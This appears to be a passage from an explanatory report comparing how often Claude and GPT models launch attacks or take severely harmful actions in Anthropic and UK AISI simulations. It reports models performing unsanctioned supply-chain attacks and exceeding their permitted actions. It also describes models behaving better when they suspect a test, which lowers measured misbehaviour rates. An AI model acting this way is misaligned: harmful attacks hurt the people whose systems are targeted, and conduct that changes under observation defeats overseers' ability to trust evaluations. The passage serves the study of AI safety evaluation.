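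Later Claude models do better in every comparison, but estimates of the improvement vary widely. In Anthropic's October replays, newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. In Anthropic's September simulations of a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was 1% or less.

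Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to training. Its main evidence is an experiment in which adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. UK AISI's researchers think the newer models may simply be better at recognising when their behaviour is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of the institute's scenarios. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and suspecting a test generally led them to hold back.

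Test recognition would have to be very common to explain the whole improvement. Suppose Opus 5 attacks 60% of the time when it suspects nothing, like Mythos 5, and never attacks when it suspects a test. Its attack rate would fall to 1% only if it suspected a test in 98% of runs. That is possible in an artificial hacking exercise, especially as a model may have suspicions that it never writes down. In Anthropic's simulations, where the rate fell from about 80% to about 30%, the same assumptions would require suspicion in 63% of runs. Both explanations may be partly right, and neither team claims to have separated them.

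A model may behave better if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but it may be more willing to attack if it thinks its targets are fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning fabricated results in 89% of the institute's scenarios, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be on a real network. Taken at face value, though, the rate is higher than for OpenAI's earlier models, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) points out, so newer models aren't always safer.

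Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, a later model, recognising a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether recognising a test makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it makes the model behave better, the miss rates developers measure for safety training are lower than the rates in real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.
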